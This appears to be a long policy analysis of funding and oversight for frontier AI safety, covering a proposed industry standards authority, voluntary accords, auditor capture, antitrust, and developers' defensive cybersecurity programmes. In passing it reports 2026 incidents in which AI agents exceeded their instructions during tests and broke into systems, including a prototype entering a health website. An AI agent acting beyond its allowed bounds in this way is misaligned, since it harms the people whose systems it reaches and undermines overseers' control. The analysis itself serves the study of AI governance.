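The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add more tests to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If the division were vague, each might assume that the other was covering a difficult area.

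The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring than it sounds because the AI companies have copied its industry funding but not, so far, its legal powers. FINRA's members fund it largely through fees, and almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that dislikes the rules therefore can't leave and carry on trading. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out how the authority would enforce its standards. A developer that left could presumably go on selling its models, unless large customers or insurers insisted on certification.

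It is also unsettled which developers would join. Meta, which prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products, and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They might come under the authority's standards later, since the authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need assessing. Until then, the authority could be missing the developers that pose the most risk. In the earlier example of three developers, most of the risk came from one careless firm, so a voluntary body that attracted only the two careful ones would barely reduce it. There is no particular reason to think that Meta is the careless firm, but developers that expect to fail a test have the most reason to stay away.

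Those left out may object instead that they would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

### What companies have promised, and what anyone can enforce

While the authority remained a plan, developers made several other commitments to outside checking.

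| Arrangement | What it pays for | Who pays | What outsiders can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal safety team, an external auditor and board oversight | Each company | Nothing directly |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong | Presumably each company | No clear mechanism |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged September 2026 | Outsiders who work inside the company and review its data | The company, or donors if the evaluator won't take its money | Nothing, unless a contract provides for it |
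| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published safety framework, which must cover the use of outside assessors | Each company | The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), which quotes much of the text, lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would independently assess the same thing, and both would send reports to a committee of the company's board.

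Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose the auditor it pays. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", so weak controls could pass if they did the little the company designed them to do. The American state laws on safety frameworks have much the same weakness.

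In December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start work before they have minimum standards to audit against. An experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but an auditor who helps to design the controls is then checking its own work. The companies could also easily miss the dates without penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Outsiders could probably intervene only if a company falsely claimed to have carried out an audit. They could then complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act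 against companies that deceive their customers.

The accord's main advantage is that Meta and Nvidia signed it, after their chief executives had opposed stronger oversight. Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies support the Paris call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Of the companies planning the standards authority, only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both agreements. Cohere's signature on the Paris call suggests that Gomez objected to the big labs' control of the rules, as he said, and not to outside testing.

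Embedded evaluators might see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting that by mid-October the company had brought in outside evaluators and let them review data, as The Business Times reported in *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*. Embedding evaluators could be especially useful for problems that arise before release, as the break-ins of 2026 did, because an evaluator who tests only the finished model would miss a dangerous episode during training.

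But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to see its problems as the staff do. The arrangement would be stronger if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval, and if the company had to explain why it ended a contract early. Clark himself said he did not think such testing should be completely voluntary.

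California's law is enforceable but requires little outside checking. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, disclose how far they were involved. It doesn't have to undergo an independent audit. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring one. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

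### Would developers control a body that they pay for?

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an overseer to serve the industry it oversees. Applied to a testing body that developers fund, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The body depends on developers for its income.
2. A harsh verdict puts some of that income at risk.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell an undeserved pass from a deserved one.
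4. The body will therefore tend to be too lenient.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still can't study an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Even with public funding, evaluators would need a legal right of access to end this dependence.

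The income an auditor risks by failing a model depends on who hires the auditor. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $10 million. If failing a bad model carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client, the expected cost is $5 million. If passing it carries a 10 percent chance of being exposed and losing $20 million of business, the expected cost is only $2 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would pass the model.

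Now suppose that all developers pay into a common fund, and a public body assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee. Failing the model no longer costs the auditor anything, while passing it still has an expected cost of $2 million, so the same auditor would report honestly.

There is good evidence from outside AI that a change of this kind works. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of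 the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled payment achieved on its own. It also concerned pollution, which a second person can measure. An AI evaluation is harder to check because two competent evaluators may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Still, a second team could rerun some of the tests on the same version of a model, which would make leniency easier to detect.

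Pooled fees also leave the developers with collective power. If six companies provide all of a body's money, no single one can punish an auditor, but together they can cut the budget or threaten to leave. Compulsory fees would solve this, and only a government can impose them. (How to set each company's fee is a separate problem.)

Besides being too lenient, a captured body might write strict rules that its members already meet and that newcomers can't afford to meet, which is roughly what Gomez fears. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is in the rules. An independent board would help more, provided that the developers can't appoint or dismiss most of its members and that smaller companies and the public have seats.

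Finding independent people may be difficult. Reported candidates for scientific adviser to the planned authority include Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder. Both know the subject unusually well, and excluding everyone with ties to developers would lose much of the available expertise. It might be more practical to let such people advise on technical questions but keep them out of decisions about companies they have ties to.

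Developers would have less control over audits if the government appointed the auditors, but governments can be captured too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That doesn't show the donation bought any particular policy. But an official who appoints auditors may answer to politicians who want the industry's money or support, so public appointment works best when the appointing body has some protection from those politicians.

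An auditor that is too lenient with its clients may still be better than none, because it might find a fault that the developer missed, and the developer would usually want to fix it. But a lenient audit can do harm when others rely on the result. If a hospital buys a system because it has a certificate, or a regulator skips its own tests, an undeserved pass can leave people less safe than if nobody had audited the model.

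### Antitrust limits on cooperation

A joint standards body also needs competitors to work together, which can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead argues that fear of legal trouble may deter labs from testing jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even where the public would benefit. The antitrust concerns he examines include agreements to restrict output, divide markets or exchange sensitive information.

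Two developers that tell each other about a new way to bypass models' safeguards run little antitrust risk. Exchanging launch dates or prices is riskier, because companies could use the information to avoid competing. An agreement to delay new models for six months restricts output, which is also how a cartel raises prices. If customers would buy only certified models, refusing to certify a competitor could amount to a boycott.

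A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would push them into cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down together because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

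Courts are more tolerant of ordinary standard-setting. Federal law also limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the government beforehand, but the limit doesn't protect the companies taking part. To qualify, the organisation must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body that three companies ran for themselves might not meet those conditions.

Felstead surveys reforms that would give labs more certainty, including safe harbours, which are legal protections for specified conduct. A narrow safe harbour for shared test methods and incident reports seems fairly easy to defend. Protection for agreed delays needs more care, since outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was necessary or just profitable. Government supervision would help. Courts have shielded some joint rules of the stock exchanges from antitrust suits because the Securities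 and Exchange Commission supervises them. The AI companies may have given up a legal protection, as well as a means of enforcement, by going ahead without federal oversight.

### Public testers or licensed private certifiers

Public money is the obvious way to pay for tests that everyone can use, because no single developer gets the whole benefit. A government tester can also use classified knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, which an industry body would struggle to do. Developers may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to a public agency than to a body their competitors help run.

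The usual objection is that governments can't keep up with AI. They pay staff less than AI companies do, and a new administration can cut an agency's budget or change its priorities. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, argued at the October meeting that governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing sector. She favoured self-regulation with input from key governments. The doubts about CAISI's resources partly support this objection, but they are also a reason to increase its funding.

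In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a compromise in which the government would license and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. In return, a certified developer would be shielded from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Specialist certifiers could pay competitive salaries and revise their standards without waiting for a legislature.

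The lawsuit protection gives developers their reason to join. If a developer expects to lose $300 million a year in misuse cases and certification costs $50 million, it gains $250 million by taking part. But people harmed by misuse would lose the $300 million in compensation. The exchange is good for the public only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for this loss and for developers' weaker incentive to be careful. Even with the protection, developers would presumably have remained liable for several of the 2026 break-ins, because the agents acted during tests, with no customer misusing them.

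Competition between certifiers could improve their work or make it worse. A developer might choose the certifier with the best evaluators, since that would impress customers. It might also choose the one most likely to approve it, as the Gujarat factories seem to have done. The government could discourage this by revoking the licences of careless certifiers, especially if their clients also lost their legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

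To revoke a certifier's licence, a government agency must first notice that the certifier is passing unsafe models. Reading the certifier's reports would not be enough, because a bad evaluation can look thorough. The agency would have to retest some of the models itself, so a system of private certifiers would still need public testers with the skills and computing power to catch the certifiers' mistakes.

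## Civil and defensive work outside the military

A certifier can check whether a model is safe to release, but a water company also needs protection from attackers who already have a capable model, no matter who developed it. AI developers know better than almost anyone what such models can do, and some have begun to help defend against these attacks.

### What counts as a non-military role

Work belongs under this heading if its purpose is to protect people or civil services from danger and its recipient is a civil body or the public. Both conditions are needed. Almost every army claims to buy its weapons to protect civilians, so purpose alone would be too loose a test. Judging only by recipient would include purchases that make nobody safer, such as a hospital's chatbot for billing questions.

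Work on software flaws is harder to classify, because it can be civil or military depending on who hears about a flaw first and what they may do with it. Armies and hospitals run much of the same software, so a flaw in the Linux operating system may expose both. If a developer reports the flaw to Linux's maintainers and they publish a fix, the work counts as civil, even though the fix also reaches every army that uses Linux, including armies at war with each other. If the developer told only a military agency, which then used the flaw to break into foreign computers, the developer would be supplying the military.

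Screening DNA orders looks easier to classify, because both the purpose and the recipient are civil. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous viruses and refuse suspicious orders, and a developer could help them build better screening software. But as with a cyber tool for hospitals, any help that only offsets the abilities of the developer's own model, such as its ability to disguise a dangerous sequence, belongs with the developer's own operations.

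Whether helping a civil agency after a cyberattack counts as a public good also depends on who caused the damage. When attackers hit American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access to its security tools and technical help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. That help counts as long as the attackers weren't using OpenAI's models, but helping the Australian government clean up after OpenAI's own prototype got into a health website would not count.

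Testing models for an intelligence service is the hardest case. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency (NSA) under an executive order of June 2026. The NSA is part of the US Defense Department. A developer that submits its own model for this testing is doing own-operations work, because it is having its own product checked for dangers. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a test of how well a model finds software flaws would help with that too. If the developer helped the agency test other companies' models, it would be hard to call the work non-military unless the agency agreed to use the results only for safety. Working with a civil tester such as CAISI is less of a problem.

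### Why money is a poor substitute

In April 2026 a hospital could not buy access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

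A developer in this position can contribute in kind by offering access to the model, staff who know how to use it, and a warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The warning may be the most valuable because it can't be bought later. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

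Suppose attackers will get such a model in month 9, and a water company needs five months to find and fix its worst flaws. If the company gets access at the start, it finishes four months before attackers have the model. If it gets access in month 7, it finishes in month 12 and is exposed for three months, and a large donation in month 9 would not make up for the delay.

Access is also of little use to a utility that has no one to run the tool. An open letter from the security industry therefore asked frontier developers for access to their models and help using them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Once a model is on general sale, though, giving access is much the same as giving a discount, and a government could achieve as much by paying for access.

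### What the programmes offer

Developers' civil work is mostly in cybersecurity so far, and most of it also brings in customers.

| Programme | What it offers | Recipients | Does it win customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | About 200 organisations, and open-source foundations | Yes, members pay after the trial period |
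| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic, August 2026) | $35 million in credits | Groups that secure open-source software | Perhaps, if they go on using Claude |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, September 2026) | $1 billion in credits | Water and electricity suppliers, local governments and other essential services | Probably, since it introduces them to a commercial product |
| Government discount (OpenAI, September 2026) | Half price for one level of Daybreak access | Verified government bodies | Yes, it is a sale |
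| AI resilience programme (OpenAI Foundation) | An unspecified part of at least $1 billion in grants | Not yet clear | Not directly |

Project Glasswing began with companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first members could easily have paid for the model, so the credits mattered less to them than getting access early. Small open-source projects, which volunteers often run, are less able to pay.

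Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that after about a month, the project's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used it to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious. They judged 91 percent to be real and 62 percent to be both real and serious.

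Far fewer of the flaws have been fixed. By late May the maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, across 680 projects, and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. In May Anthropic had explained the low number partly by the 90 days that maintainers normally have before a flaw becomes public. That explanation is weaker for the November figure, because the May reports were by then more than five months old. Anthropic also thought its count missed some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

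The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he found something "fishy" in the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Some secrecy is justified because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the claims. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings that Anthropic had published and found 18 flaws that were already fixed when Anthropic reported them. That is a small number, but VulnCheck expects the problem to grow as unreported findings get older.

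Finding a flaw contributes little if nobody fixes it, and a list of thousands of unfixed flaws is dangerous if it leaks. The slow step is now human work, yet Anthropic's original offer had up to $25 of credits for every dollar of cash. More cash to pay maintainers might have been more useful. Credits can help somewhat because models can write fixes too, and the Defender Advantage Fund is partly meant to support that work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the fund and also announces that business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 at the usual rates. The paid product may be doing at least as much good as the gifts. In its first three weeks, its users fixed over 2,100 flaws with an earlier model, because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer.

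OpenAI's Daybreak is a commercial set of cybersecurity models and tools. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company committed $1 billion to subsidise access for essential services around the world. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation through which thousands of public bodies share warnings about attacks. More than 35 products and services from other security companies will also use OpenAI's models. The programme is too new to judge by its results. In the smaller round of help to water systems, the teams wrote fixes and confirmed that they worked without shutting off the water.

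A week after announcing the $1 billion, OpenAI offered every verified government body half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its tier for defenders. The more powerful Daybreak Red stayed at full price. A half-price sale can still be profitable, so OpenAI gives something up only if the agency would otherwise have paid more. The phrase "every verified government entity" also seems to include armed forces, so some of the discount may support military work.

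The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gives money, which can pay salaries where credits can't. But its pledges are hard to count as safety work. Only part of the $1 billion is for safety, and OpenAI says the earlier $25 billion is for both curing diseases and AI resilience, so the Foundation could keep the larger promise while spending very little on resilience. The first $100 million of its life sciences grants went to work on diseases such as Alzheimer's, according to Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. That research could do a great deal of good, but counting it as a safety contribution would mean counting the work of nearly any medical charity too.

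### The dispute over military use

The same companies also supply armed forces. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The open question for these developers is which military uses to allow, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department went to court over it.

The department had used Claude since March 2025 under a special usage policy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account in court of what followed. In September 2025, according to that account, the department insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

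On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It also tried to stop its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The US armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

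The department had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts:

- In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under the first law. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) she called the government's record "slim". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment.
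- In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law, as the majority read it, doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. It was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives might depend on it. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

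In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the broader ban.

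The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree even about what Anthropic's limits are. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on television in November that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic describes. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI's military contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. As written, these limits look similar to Anthropic's, and it isn't clear why the Pentagon accepts only OpenAI's.

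### Should developers limit military supply?

One argument for putting civil work first is that more countries benefit from it. A fix to widely used software protects hospitals in every country, while a better targeting system protects one country and may endanger another. Armies can also pay for the help they want, while many water companies can't, so a developer's free help probably achieves more when it goes to civil organizations.

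A separate reason to limit military use is that developers can't yet reliably keep their agents within bounds, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. An agent that exceeds its instructions is far more dangerous if it controls a weapon. Mass surveillance is a concern even if the system works as intended. Some of it may be lawful only because legislators didn't foresee that a machine could read everything the government collects, so allowing "all lawful uses" may permit more than voters would accept.

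The opposing argument is that national defence also contributes to safety. A hostile state with much better military AI than its neighbours might attack them, and a developer that helps prevent this could save more lives than one that repairs software. Anthropic partly accepts this argument, since it says the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Refusing a contract may also achieve little if a less careful rival takes it. According to TechSpot, court documents showed that OpenAI and others were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government.

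Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the armed forces depend on its product. He argues that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, and that voters can't remove a company's executives.

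This is a strong argument for letting the department buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling did not prevent, but a much weaker one for punishing a supplier that states its limits before signing. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the appeals court's majority treated the way Anthropic trains Claude as part of the risk. If that reading stands, a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models to refuse less. This could make them less safe for everyone else unless the developer keeps a separate version for the armed forces.

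Supplying a military can therefore make people safer, but it is still a military role. If a developer gave an army free defensive tools, that could fairly count as a contribution to national defence, with a separate entry in the accounts.

Limiting military supply has not stopped Anthropic from doing civil work with the same government. Other federal agencies still use its models, and in August it was working with the government to give more operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos. But the limits have been expensive. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* stresses that this is the company's own figure. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, but a smaller developer might not have been able to keep such limits in place.

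### Selling both the hazard and the defence

Giving away cyber defence is awkward for an AI developer, because its own models are part of the reason people need it. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted a blogger who asked why Anthropic reported flaws without attaching fixes, and who thought it looked like "pressure to pay for protection". One defence of Anthropic is that careless automatic fixes can break software, and that maintainers already complain about poor AI-generated reports. This is stronger than the commenter's own suggestion that Mythos might not be able to write fixes, because Anthropic had said a few days earlier that many of its partners were using the model to write them.

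Suppose a water company expects to lose $1 million a year to cyberattacks. A developer then releases a new model that helps attackers, which raises the expected loss to $5 million. The developer then offers a defensive tool that cuts the expected loss to $2 million, and charges $2 million a year for it.

| Situation | Loss from attacks | Cost of the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
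| After the release, without the tool | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| After the release, paying for the tool | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| After the release, with the tool free | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

The water company buys the tool because doing so saves it $1 million, and it may be satisfied with the purchase. But it is still $3 million a year worse off than before the release, while the developer earns $2 million in new revenue only because of the hazard. Giving the tool away for free wouldn't fully repair the harm, because the company would still be $1 million worse off.

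The objection is much weaker if a rival would soon have released an equally dangerous model anyway. The company would then have faced the same $5 million loss, and the developer's tool leaves it better off even at full price. Anthropic made a plausible argument of this kind when it predicted that others would catch up within a year. But every frontier developer can say the same about the others. If they are all correct, no single developer is to blame for the timing, but together they still created the hazard and sell the remedy.

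Some of the hazard predates AI, since the OpenBSD flaw was there for 27 years and a skilled human attacker could have found it. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off the market while it worked on safeguards, which gave defenders time and presumably cost it sales. A company that only wanted to profit from fear would have had little reason to do this, except perhaps to gain a reputation for caution, and even then the delay would have helped defenders.

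A developer's earnings from the hazard depend on how it designs the help. A subscription that scans for new flaws every month brings in more money when attacks remain a threat, while rebuilding a program so that a whole class of attack no longer works reduces the demand for scanning. The Defender Advantage Fund includes grants for such rebuilding, which is some evidence against the objection, although $35 million in credits is small compared with what Anthropic could earn from security customers.

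The conflict of interest would matter less if the developers didn't run the programmes themselves. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Such a body could take credits and cash from several developers, choose the hospitals and software projects that most need help, and let them use whichever model works best, regardless of who made it. It could also pay maintainers to fix flaws, work that earns the developers nothing.

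## Arguments for dividing the obligation, and whether one part can replace another

The argument from comparative advantage is that if an independent body could run civil work better than developers can, perhaps developers owe only the money and the models, and others should do the rest. Two other arguments for dividing the obligation are based on developers' conflicts of interest and on the safety work that markets fail to pay for. Each of the three supports a different part of the division, but none settles whether a developer may do less of one part of its obligation because it has done more of another.

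### Comparative advantage

The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety takes several kinds of work, such as fixing models, testing them and protecting people from them.
2. Developers have the models, the computing power and the staff, while outsiders have independence.
3. More gets done if each party does the work for which it gives up the least.
4. Developers should therefore fix their own models, leave much of the judging to outsiders, and supply outsiders with the things that only a developer has.

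An outsider can have a comparative advantage in testing even if the developer is faster at it. Suppose that in a month a developer's team can make eight fixes or run four tests, and an outside team can make one fix or run two tests. The developer gives up two fixes for each test it runs, while the outsiders give up only half a fix. If the outsiders take over one test from the developer, the two teams together make one and a half more fixes. Any benefit from the outsiders' independence would be additional.

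The example is about who should do the work, not who should pay for it. The developer might still owe the outsiders' wages.

The weakest premise is that outsiders are independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that whoever controls an evaluator's computing power, funding and access to models also limits what the evaluator can find out. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any models, though this doesn't prove it couldn't have. But in every case where evaluators designed a test without controlling the resources behind it, they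 had at most partial independence.

Adan and colleagues also treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Outsiders who receive credits from a developer may therefore be less independent than those who receive cash.

The best reply is that developers can give up some of this control by contract. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the non-profit evaluator METR office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says Anthropic can require METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer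 data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also requires such evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially.

This largely answers the objection, but only for one evaluator at one company. Infobae reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has its access because Anthropic chose to grant it. So the premise should probably say that outsiders *can* be independent if developers or governments give them the means. Providing those means would then be part of what developers owe.

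### Conflict of interest

A developer has a financial reason to judge its own model safe, because it can then sell the model instead of spending more money or waiting. People tend to reach the verdict they gain from, often without noticing. The public can't easily correct the error, because the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. So no developer should be the sole judge of its own safety, and each should make it possible for someone else to check.

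*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including how they use models internally and how they make decisions.

But an outside evaluator may also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example. They add that evaluators who take no money may still soften a report to keep their access to the next model.

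The reply is that people can change the arrangements that create this second conflict, whereas a developer will always have an interest in its own product. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues got more truthful reports from auditors by changing how the auditors were assigned, paid and checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay AI auditors, but they don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

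An auditor who is honest but sees only what the company shows is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. In the meantime, they propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would give an honest company a reason to open its records, but it wouldn't expose records the auditor doesn't know exist.

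The conflict-of-interest argument supports outside testing and auditing, but it is not a reason for a developer to pay for hospital software or epidemic preparedness. It also applies when a developer wants to substitute one contribution for another, because the developer has a conflict of interest if it decides how much its own donation is worth.

### Undersupply

Markets pay for safety work that helps sell a product, but, as the earlier calculation about research suggested, they pay too little for work that mostly benefits rivals and the public. If some of this missing work is worth more than it costs, someone has to fund or require it, and on this argument that responsibility should fall to developers.

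Outside evaluation seems to be in short supply. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators couldn't have met the demand if every frontier developer had asked for an audit at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

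Having few people to check AI systems doesn't by itself show that there are too few. Few people inspect nuclear submarines, and there may be enough of them. Stronger evidence of a shortage is that nobody was doing some kinds of checking at all. But some of the gap may close without any new obligation. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make businesses more confident about using AI, and if they're right, customers and insurers may start to pay for audits.

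The more serious objection is that a shortage of a public good doesn't show who should pay for it. Markets undersupply lighthouses and basic research too, and taxpayers usually fund them, as Friedman would prefer.

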